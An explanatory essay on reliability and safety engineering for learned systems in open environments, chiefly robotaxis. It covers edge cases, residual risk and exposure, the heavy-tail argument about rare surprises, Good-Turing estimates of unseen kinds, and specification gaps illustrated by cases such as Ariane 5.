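# Unexpected situations in open environments and reliability engineering for learned systems

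## Open environments, edge cases and residual risk

An open environment, which engineers also call an "open context", is a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. A public street is the standard example. Machines already work in open environments in large numbers. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, had driverless cars in 11 US cities by July 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). These cars are learned systems, meaning that much of their behaviour comes from training on data. In conventional software, engineers write out the behaviour explicitly, usually from a specification. Reliability engineering is the discipline of working out how often a machine fails, why, and what to do about it. It normally starts from a list of the things that can happen to the machine, but on a street that list is never complete.

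In a factory, the list of possible hazards is nearly complete. The trade magazine ISHN describes how an industrial robot typically works in a cell, where a fence sets a fixed perimeter and opening a guard cuts the power. Parts arrive in known shapes at known places. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, can therefore catalogue the hazards of industrial robots by application and process, as it does in its technical manual. The list can still miss a hazard. ISHN also reports that a worker entered a robot cage to free a jammed arm without locking out the power. Freeing the arm tripped a light-beam sensor, and the arm cycled and struck the worker. Such an accident adds one hazard to the list, and one rule, locking out the power before going in, covers every later instance of it.

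A street is an open environment because nobody controls what enters it. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, the Bosch engineers Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) write that an open context has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no formal description of it can be complete. They add that it keeps changing, so a product may meet things that did not exist when it was released. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the road carrying a disco ball.

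Restricting where and when a machine works reduces the number of unexpected situations it meets but does not eliminate them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that systems in open worlds meet novel things even within their operational design domain, the conditions their designers chose for them. A taxi that runs only on dry days in one suburb will meet fewer surprises, but it will still meet some.

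### Inside a learned driving system

A driving system receives continuous data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many systems also use a detailed map. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, such as vans, cyclists and traffic cones, with their positions. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and controllers turn these into steering and braking. In a learned system, some or all of these stages are trained. For perception, people draw a box around each object in a very large set of images and label it. A training procedure then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs closely match the labels. Newer "end-to-end" designs train the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving path, with few or no hand-written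 steps in between.

The training data does the job that a written specification does for conventional software, but it has gaps, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. As the National Academies explain, safety then rests on an assumption of smoothness: an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This often holds, but a network can also learn the wrong cue, like the classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Training also tends to make a network more accurate on common cases but less accurate on uncommon ones, because that lowers the average error.

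### What counts as an edge case

In everyday industry usage, an edge case is something odd that a driver would rarely see. Tech Brew notes that many robotaxi incidents in the news do not fit this definition, including Waymo's trouble with school buses, because school buses are common.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. Koopman thinks that how unusual something looks to a person is the wrong test. If the data came from drives that avoided construction zones, a high-visibility vest is an edge case. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks. A school bus can also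 be an edge case if the training data has too few of them, even in a city where people see one every morning.

Koopman illustrates the idea with a plot in which each training example is a dot, placed according to two measured properties of the road. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Point A falls in the gap between them and might represent a damp road without puddles after the rain has stopped. The system has no examples from that region, so it may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response could be something in between. Whether it responds correctly depends on the smoothness assumption. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might represent a frozen or flooded road. There are no examples beyond it, so the system cannot interpolate and has no basis for any response.

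A third type would not stand out on such a plot, because every element is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, any decent training set contains stop signs, poles and people, but two scenes with all three can differ by little more than whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If it is fixed and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is holding the pole up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car should stay stopped until they turn the sign to "slow".

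Something of this sort may have happened on a California freeway on November 6, 2026. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared, a routine manoeuvre, when a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. Brian Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the passenger video. Patrol cars, a queue and an open stretch of road are each ordinary, but together they meant that nobody was to pass. The video does not establish why the car moved as it did, so the incident is only a possible example.

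Koopman argues in one essay that, absent an equipment defect, any mistake by an automated vehicle means *by definition* that it met an edge case. This definition seems too broad to be useful. Because it applies to every such failure, it can't explain any particular one. It also hides the possibility that the data covered a situation well and the network still learned the wrong thing from it. *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, another Koopman essay, describes an edge case as a situation the system "has not been properly trained for or cannot otherwise handle". This wording covers gaps in the design as well as the data, so it also fits conventional software. An edge case is therefore a situation that the system's design or training data did not adequately cover, and why a given failure happened remains a separate question.

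### Hazard, risk and exposure

Many edge cases are harmless, such as when a car mistakes a disco ball for a traffic cone and drives safely round it. To identify the dangerous ones, engineers use terms that are older than machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines most of these terms.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a vehicle, a useful narrower definition is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. A car driving at 40 miles an hour with software that misses pedestrians in yellow is in a hazardous state even on an empty road, although the harm can occur only when such a pedestrian is present. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a crash that happens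 once in many millions of miles can pose a greater risk than a weekly scrape.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and there is always some. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so a safe product is one whose residual risk society accepts. The guide recommends avoiding the word "safe" where it might sound like a promise of no risk. Poddey and colleagues also argue that a complex system in an open context will never be entirely free of risk, because nobody can check it against a complete description of the world. For Koopman, the practical question is whether engineers can catch enough edge cases that people will accept the risk from those still to come. Koopman thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and calls it "easily a decade away", if it is reachable at all.

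To say how much risk remains, someone has to count failures and divide by exposure, the amount of operation over which the failures occurred. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and a rate that corresponds to about 182 crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

182 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 0.67 crashes per million miles

The company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Over the same distance, that would have meant about 1,023 crashes, 841 more than Waymo had. Waymo did the comparison itself, but outsiders can repeat it because it uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator. The benchmark is less certain than Waymo's rate because it includes an upward correction for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without the correction,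 the benchmark is roughly 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's rate. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the company reports 0.01 per million miles against a human benchmark of 0.21, but its 0.01 is based on about three crashes.

Miles are not always the right exposure. Between August 2025 and early March 2026 the Austin school district issued 25 tickets to Waymo for passing stopped school buses, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Dividing 25 by all the miles driven in Austin would give a small and nearly meaningless number, since on most of those miles there was no school bus. The exposure that matters is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped bus. (A warning for anyone who goes on to read the standards: in ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, "exposure" means how often an operating situation arises, as the consultancy Kugler Maag explains.)

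### Reliability and safety

Reliability is about whether a system does its specified job, and safety is about whether it causes harm. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, makes a similar distinction. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together. A car that will not start is unreliable but endangers nobody. A system that reliably does its specified job but causes harm is more troublesome.

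Shortly after 2am on March 1, 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in downtown Austin. The ambulance had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and moved it within two minutes of arriving, and city officials said this blockage did not affect patient care. At a later city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle, fire officials said four or five more Waymos had blocked ambulances a few blocks away while firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on.

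The first car hit nothing, so it met a specification about collisions, and stopping is usually the cautious response for a vehicle that cannot interpret its situation. But it was also a hazard in the sense above, because it blocked an ambulance's path and the harm depended on whether another street was open. A rate of injury crashes does not capture this. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, nonetheless treated such blockages as a safety matter in its July 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. It described "a clear pattern" of them and told developers to put their resources into fixing it immediately.

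Arguably, a proper specification would have included making way for ambulances, so the car was unreliable after all. But someone would have to anticipate the ambulance, the firefighter's hand signal, and every other situation that might come up. An engineer can hope to write a complete specification for a factory cell, and a machine that meets it will be close to safe. A specification for driving on a street is always incomplete, so a system can meet all of it and still hurt people.

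### The order of the work

For most safety-critical machines, engineers follow a well-established sequence. They identify hazards, estimate the risks, design measures against them, write those measures down as requirements, build the system, check it, and monitor it in use. The National Academies argue that an open world adds a permanent loop in which someone has to notice each novelty, collect data on it, retrain the system and adjust its behaviour.

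Engineers first limit where and when a learned system may operate, so that they have fewer conditions to analyse. Within those limits, they look for hazards and the circumstances that could trigger them. They measure the remaining risk from operating records, but these contain few examples of the rarest situations, so engineers stage those on a track or in simulation. They will still miss some situations, so the system needs a way to cope when one occurs, such as stopping somewhere harmless or calling on remote human operators. Engineers then repair the system and check whether the repair worked. Finally, the developer has to argue, in a structured document called a safety case, that the residual risk is acceptable. Poddey and colleagues warn that no one can settle that argument permanently, because the road environment keeps changing after the car is deployed.

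## Why new situations keep appearing

Some situations on a street are new to a machine because they are rare. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) mention a kangaroo in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* and add that one can always come up with another type of scenario. Large samples miss such situations. Koopman compares the problem to learning the Powerball lottery's payouts from a million purchased tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the sample has about a 0.3% chance of including a winning ticket, even though that prize is why many people play.

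Combinations of ordinary features are a much larger source of new situations. If 20 yes-or-no conditions describe a scene, such as whether it is raining and whether there is a cyclist, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible scenes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) uses this kind of count to work out how much of the possible variety a set of test drives covers. The true number is smaller because some conditions depend on others. For example, a rule that overtaking requires more than one lane removes a quarter of the combinations, leaving 786,432.

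Most of these combinations are very rare, and many require no special behaviour, but rare combinations can be common as a group. Suppose each of the 20 conditions holds in one scene out of ten, independently of the others. A particular set of five conditions, with the other 15 absent, then occurs in about one scene in 486,000. There are 15,504 such sets, so about 3% of all scenes have exactly five of the conditions.

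The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar argument about interactions between a machine's parts. For a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, the essay gives 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. This is too high because it counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still too many to check one at a time, though this count doesn't show how many of them would ever cause trouble.

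The world also changes after the training data is collected. New kinds of vehicle appear, and roadworks move. A car taken to a new city also encounters new situations, because driving customs are local. Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh include chairs that reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

People may also change their behaviour because of the machine. A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis always brake might step out in front of one more readily than in front of a human-driven car. It is hard to say how common this is, but if it happens, data from before the launch would not show it, because the robotaxis cause the behaviour.

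### The heavy-tail argument

A long list of possible situations becomes a practical problem if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of all events. If a few dozen kinds caused nearly all the trouble instead, engineers could fix those and accept the rest.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, showed the difference with two invented cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and its developer drives a billion test miles. (That distance is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman got it by assuming one critical mishap per 100 million miles and testing for up to ten times as long.)

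In one case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once per 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other case there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once per 100 billion miles. The developer still meets about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is of a different kind, and together they cover only about 1% of the kinds that exist. Even if every fix works perfectly, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the car will meet one of them every

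100 billion miles ÷ 99,000 ≈ 1.01 million miles

A billion miles of testing has therefore bought an improvement of 1%.

| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met, if nothing is fixed on the way | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

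Koopman had raised this problem a few months earlier in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, warning that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by repeatedly driving, failing and fixing. This cycle works in the 100-kind case, where a developer who fixes each kind the first time it appears removes half of them within about 69 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, removing half takes about 69 billion miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, about 93% of the kinds would have appeared in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

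Real streets probably have some of both. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 fairly frequent kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones. A billion miles of driving and fixing would then roughly double the distance between surprises, to about 2.02 million miles. After that, progress would almost stop, so the early improvement would be a poor guide to later progress. Koopman did not claim to know that real streets are like this, and the slide that applies the idea to them is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

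### Estimating how much is still unseen

Before any fixes, surprises are equally frequent in both of Koopman's cases, so a developer who tracks only the rate cannot tell them apart. The difference is in how often the same kind comes up again. Statisticians have a simple way of using this, the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all surprises seen

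*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. If we remove one surprise from the log and no other of its kind remains, that surprise would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when its kind appears once in the log. Repeating this for every entry gives the share of surprises that would have been new, which is the formula above.

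With 100 kinds and 1,000 surprises, almost no kind appears only once, so the estimate is close to 0, which is right. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is about 0.99, which is also right.

The developer could learn this well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, the estimate would be about 0.37 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. After ten surprises, the estimates would be about 0.9 and almost 1, which are too close to distinguish the two cases. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at no more than about 0.62 divided by the number of observations, so the typical error is at most about 0.08 for 100 surprises and 0.025 for 1,000.

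These figures assume that surprises are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and driving breaks this assumption in several ways. A fleet that expands into a new city draws from a different distribution. Surprises also arrive in clusters. If a power cut confuses 200 cars at once, the log gains 200 entries of a single kind. Adding these to 100 surprises that were all different would lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.33, although the developer would have learned nothing about the rest of the tail.

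Fixing failures also distorts the estimate. Once engineers have fixed a kind of surprise, it stops causing failures, so it never appears in the failure log again. Every kind then appears exactly once, and the estimate is 1 even if there are only 100 kinds. To avoid this, the developer has to keep counting encounters with a situation after the car has learned to handle it, or replay new recordings through the old software.

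### Deciding what counts as one kind

The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the surprises into kinds. If every difference in lighting or clothing counts as a new kind, no kind repeats and the estimate is 1. If every surprise counts as "something odd in the road", there is only one kind and the estimate is 0.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, analyzed 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors that two people wore during everyday activities. They divided the recordings into 14 states by activity alone, then into 44 by adding the tilt of the sensor, and 78 by adding the intensity of movement. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings fell into states with few examples. Merging states cannot increase that share, so a coarse classification gives a lower bound on how much is poorly covered.

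Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples, both for a finely divided set of sensor recordings and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take this match as a sign of a general property of deployed machine learning. That seems too strong, because the figure depends on the number of records and how finely they are divided, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave most codes with only a few. Both figures are also shares of the recorded data, which contains nothing unseen, so they are not Good-Turing estimates.

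The same difficulty affects another way of judging whether a list of situations is complete. Hauer and colleagues treat finding every type of scenario like collecting a full set of football stickers. They assume there is one more type that nobody has seen yet, give it a probability, and calculate how many scenarios a developer must record to be 95% sure of having met every type, including that one. In most of their examples, the number is about 3,000 if the unseen type makes up one scenario in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it makes up one in 10,000. If the developer has recorded that many and found nothing new, the list counts as complete.

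However, this test can only rule out kinds of surprise above the chosen frequency. Koopman's 100,000 kinds each make up one surprise in 100,000, so they would all fall below both thresholds even though together they account for every surprise. The Good-Turing method is more useful here because it estimates the combined frequency of the unseen kinds.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the sticker method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories, and the researchers looked for types as rare as one scene in 1,000. To call the list complete, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their 9,841 training scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but badly incomplete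 with 128. The figures are approximate because the full calculation would have taken too much computing, but the jump is much too large to be explained by the approximation. The researchers found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

For safety engineering, it is natural to count two surprises as the same kind if one repair would handle both. Koopman's arithmetic already implies this definition, since it removes one kind per fix. The number of kinds therefore depends on the car as well as the street. A car that needs a separate repair for every sort of costume faces many more kinds of surprise than a car that recognises a person in any clothing.

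### Measurements of rare driving events

The available measurements show that unusual events are rare and that extreme ones are more common than simple models predict. They provide less evidence about how many kinds of unusual events there are.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's engineers searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes. Their software flagged 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what it flagged, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. Xu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 11 broad categories, including construction, cut-ins, debris and "others", which are far too coarse for a useful Good-Turing estimate. The search rules also relied on what Waymo's existing software could label, so the search might have missed situations that the software misread completely.

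Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how far vehicles depart from their expected acceleration, using recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They used a neural network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the likely spread around it, then counted how often the real value was more than five standard deviations from the prediction. On average, this happened about 71,000 times as often as a normal distribution would predict. A power law, in which the probability of a deviation falls much more slowly as its size grows, came close to the observed frequency.

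Part of that gap may come from a network that predicted too narrow a spread. A standard bell curve puts about six values in ten million beyond five standard deviations, so a factor of 71,000 would mean that about 4% of the observations were that extreme. The heavy tail also concerns only the size of the deviations, so a thousand cases of harsh braking could all have the same cause and need only one fix. Chen and colleagues give good reason to distrust simulations that assume a bell curve, but their result does not show which of Koopman's two cases is closer to the truth.

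### The case against the heavy-tail argument

Koopman's arithmetic can be correct even if a car can handle some kinds of surprise it has never met. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway will still try to avoid it. One commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that people have fallback rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when people don't know exactly what the thing is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) takes the long tail seriously but also notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if nobody saw it during development.

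*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) builds on this. It accepts that nobody can collect enough data on rare events, and concludes that cars should be able to reason from common-sense principles. In Koopman's terms, this single general ability could remove thousands of kinds of surprise.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) gives some evidence that at least some hard cases that had looked like separate problems were the result of a few missing skills. It compares a new planning program, RAD, with a rival called PDM-Closed. Both came close to human experts on ordinary scenarios, but on a set of hard scenarios PDM-Closed fell short of the humans by about twice as much as RAD did. RAD's advantage came from general abilities, such as changing lanes and replanning when the layout of the road changes, and it had no special rules for the hard cases.

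Another objection is that a single event can do only so much harm. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* begins with a fire insurer whose possible claims have no upper limit, so its expected loss is infinite however many common fires it prevents. Commenters replied that no insurer can lose more than the total value of its policies. The essay's author agreed that the size of an event usually has a limit, and that long tails are difficult because of the combined frequency of many rare events. A single car crash can likewise hurt only so many people, but that limit is less reassuring for a fleet that runs the same software. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns that anyone who argues that losses from unhandled edge cases are rare enough must also address the chance that edge cases occur together.

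If harm per event has a limit, then the number of unseen kinds doesn't matter in itself. What matters is the risk from all of them combined:

surprises per mile × share that are of unseen kinds × average harm per surprise

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, Koopman's car meets about 0.99 unfamiliar ones per million miles. If one in 100 of these injured someone, they would cause about one injury per 100 million miles. Society might well accept that rate, even though fixing the kinds one by one would hardly reduce it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is well below its human benchmark, which suggests that a car can keep meeting surprises and still do less harm than human drivers.

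This objection seems logically correct to me. The heavy tail limits how much a developer can improve by fixing failures one at a time, but it does not show that the starting level of risk is too high.

### Koopman's reply

Koopman accepts that the combined risk is what counts, and defines the heavy tail partly by it. The disagreement is about how well machines cope with what they have not seen. Koopman agrees that people cope fairly well, and recalls driving toward a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something felt wrong, so Koopman slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash that was invisible from the car. Driving between the two would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

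Koopman argues that machine learning "has no common sense" and imitates it unevenly at best. It also tends to be overconfident in situations it has not learned, so it may carry on where a person would slow down. Koopman expects training data from generative AI to help with some new combinations, but probably not enough. Robotaxi companies still employ people to help their cars remotely, which Koopman takes as an admission that the cars cannot handle rare situations alone.

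A recent test partly supports both sides. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual driving scenarios over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored each model's planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A score of 4 means the path is reasonable but ignores the instruction, such as going straight on when told to turn right. Three driving models that do not write out their reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Of four that do, three scored higher, with Alpamayo 2 the highest at 5.06, and the fourth scored 3.13.

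Newer models generalise better to rare scenes, but they are still far from expert driving. It is doubtful that their written reasoning explains the improvement. When Wagner and colleagues hid Alpamayo 2's reasoning from the part of the model that chooses the path, its score changed only from 5.06 to 5.10.

The test also complicates Koopman's claim about common sense. For eight of the ten models that wrote out their reasoning, the described action was usually better than the planned path when the two disagreed. The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, and their paths were better than their descriptions. The other eight often described the right action in an unusual scene but planned a path that did not follow it, which looks more like a problem of connecting knowledge to steering than a complete lack of knowledge. The general-purpose models in the test, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini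 3.6 Flash, were not their makers' strongest, so the scores do not show the limit of what current AI can do. Other road users in the test also did not react to the planned paths, although they would on a street.

### Data that would decide between them

A developer with a large fleet could resolve much of this from its own logs. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), another Koopman post, describes a starting point adapted from a method software engineers have used for over 40 years to predict how many bugs remain. The developer tracks how often surprises occur and separates real gaps in what the designers knew from ordinary programming mistakes. The developer also has to look for surprises that did no harm, including near misses, or the count will be too low.

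Developers could tell a heavy tail from a light one only if the log also recorded the kind of each surprise, using sorting rules they had fixed in advance. Ideally, two teams would sort the same log separately, at several levels of detail. If the Good-Turing estimate falls steadily with mileage at every reasonable level of detail, the tail is light enough for driving and fixing to work. If the estimate stays close to 1, Koopman's second case is the better description.

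Testing the claim about generalisation requires a different comparison, between the total fall in surprises and the share caused by the kinds that engineers repaired. Suppose engineers repair 50 kinds of surprise that had caused 5% of the total. If the system learns only those cases, surprises should fall by about 5%. If it generalises, they should fall by more, because the retraining also helps with kinds that nobody worked on. Engineers could test this more directly by leaving one kind of scene, such as those with a school bus, out of the training data and then checking how the car behaves around one. Both tests assume that the repairs work, which is not always true.

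Both sides could also be partly right. The estimate could stay near 1 while the harm per surprise remained so low that the combined risk was acceptable. The log therefore has to record how serious each surprise was, or could easily have been. Even a large fleet may have too few examples of the rarest and worst outcomes for a precise answer.

A changing world makes all these measurements harder to interpret. As *Surprise Metrics* notes, a rising rate of surprises can mean that the software has got worse or the streets have changed. One way to tell is to keep an old version of the software and run it on new recordings from the same area. If that unchanged version encounters more surprises per mile than it did a year earlier, changes in the streets are the more likely cause.

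## Telling open-world failures from machine-learning failures

When a robotaxi mishandles a strange scene, the right repair depends on the cause. People often blame the neural network, but more training images will not help if nobody decided what the car should do in such a scene. The car then needs a new rule, which will work only if the network can recognise the object that the rule is about.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that much of what people call an AI safety problem comes from the open environment and would remain if developers replaced every neural network with hand-written code. The paper also argues that researchers and standards bodies separate "AI-related" problems from other problems too strictly.

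That position paper does not count failures of either sort. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by engineers at Bosch, draws a similar boundary but puts more on the machine-learning side. Eight of its 14 concerns come under headings specific to deep learning, and the other six would apply to any driving component. However, a single concern about the open environment could account for most of the accidents.

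### Uncertainty in the world, the observations and the system

Nolte and colleagues build on two diagrams from Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). One diagram describes any system in an open environment. The world is complex and unpredictable, and the system observes it through noisy sensors with limited range and resolution. The system must make decisions from incomplete information, and it may itself be too complex for anyone to predict. In Burton and Herd's version, all this leads to uncertainty about whether a safety argument holds, which Nolte and colleagues replace with residual risk.

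The other diagram applies the same layers to a learned component. The table shows how the layers correspond, using the example of a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vehicles.

| Any system | Learned component | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World | Range of inputs, and the task | The requirements never mention hidden pedestrians |
| Observations | Training and test data | No labels mark the areas that parked vehicles hide |
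| Decision-making system | Trained model | The network misses a pedestrian who is half visible |

Nolte and colleagues treat only the data and the model as specific to machine learning. If the requirements omit hidden areas, a car may pass the parked vehicles too fast to stop, whatever software it runs. They would first require the car to respond to people who might be hidden. If neural networks do the perception and planning, it follows that the training set must contain labelled hidden areas. An engineer who started with the data would not know which labels to ask for.

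Burton and Herd also write the requirement on a learned component as a contract:

if an input *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, the model's output *M(i)* must satisfy the guarantee *G*

For a pedestrian detector, *A* might be that pedestrians are at least partly visible, and *G* that the detector locates each one to within 20 centimetres. The car could hit someone who was completely hidden, which violates *A*. It could also hit someone even though the detector satisfied *G*, because *G* was too weak and nothing required the car to predict where the person would walk. Burton and Herd call both cases specification insufficiencies. If the detector violates *G*, they call it a performance insufficiency.

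No realistic model satisfies the contract every time, so Burton and Herd require only that it does so with a high enough probability. That probability depends on how often each input occurs, which nobody knows exactly in an open environment. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 at night and one in 10,000 by day. If 10% of the test images were taken at night, it misses about 11 pedestrians in 10,000. If 40% of real encounters happen at night, it misses about 41. The network is the same in both calculations, so the underestimate comes from a wrong assumption about how often encounters happen at night.

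### The same problem in conventional software

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) takes the story from a book that cites newspaper reports of the time. By Smith's account, the program worked correctly according to its designers' model, but that model was too simple.

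Smith also gives two examples involving traffic lights. Some lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger a change. At one junction, Smith saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was only halfway through. Both would count as edge cases for a self-driving car, but neither traffic-light system had any training data.

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found while integrating and testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. In about half of them (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function, but it behaved wrongly. Others were wrong values for a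 limit or condition, or omissions, often of a check that incoming data was reasonable.

Lutz then looked for the human mistake behind each error. For errors outside the interfaces between components, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors in this group.

Requirements can be missing even when the world is predictable. Many of the interface errors arose because nobody had documented how the hardware behaved, or because the hardware and software teams communicated poorly, and better communication could have prevented them. But engineers seem unable to find out everything in advance, even about spacecraft. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers continue to discover requirements after deployment.

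The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996 because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Easterbrook (2005) describes the failure in lecture slides. An analysis for Ariane 4 had concluded that a certain number could not physically grow too large for the space the program gave it. To save processor time, the engineers left out code to handle an overflow. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number overflowed.

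The designers had assumed that any such fault would be a random hardware failure, so the guidance unit shut down to let a backup take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket began to disintegrate about two seconds later.

The Ariane 5 failure came from an assumption that was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Engineers could have predicted the new rocket's flight path, so the failure was not a surprise from an open environment. Burton and Herd warn that assumptions can become false in this way when a system's surroundings change or when developers adapt it to a new task. A robotaxi company takes the same risk when it moves its software to a new city.

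### Why a proof of correctness is not enough

Computer scientists can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but Smith argues that there is no reason to think such a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. Engineers begin with a simplified model of the world. In terms of that model, they write a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, and a program, which describes how to achieve it. The proof compares the program only with the specification, so it doesn't test whether either one fits the world.

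Smith's simplest example is a factoring program whose specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. This satisfies the specification, whose author forgot to rule out 1. Even if the specification also requires that neither A nor B be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

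Specifications for physical things are harder still. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that fixes its temperature, power use, cost and volume. A refrigerator that flung projectiles whenever someone opened the door could satisfy the contract. The contract can also be too strict, since a good refrigerator will miss its target temperature if the owner puts a running toaster inside. People normally handle such cases with common sense.

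When Smith wrote, verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. It can now handle much larger ones, but Smith's argument does not depend on program size. The argument also applies to simulation, because engineers build the simulator from a model too.

Poddey and colleagues call the difference between a situation and the engineers' description of it a "deductive gap". They point out that its effects are systematic, unlike those of random hardware faults. Every copy of the software has the same gap, which is why Ariane 5's backup system, running the same software, also failed.

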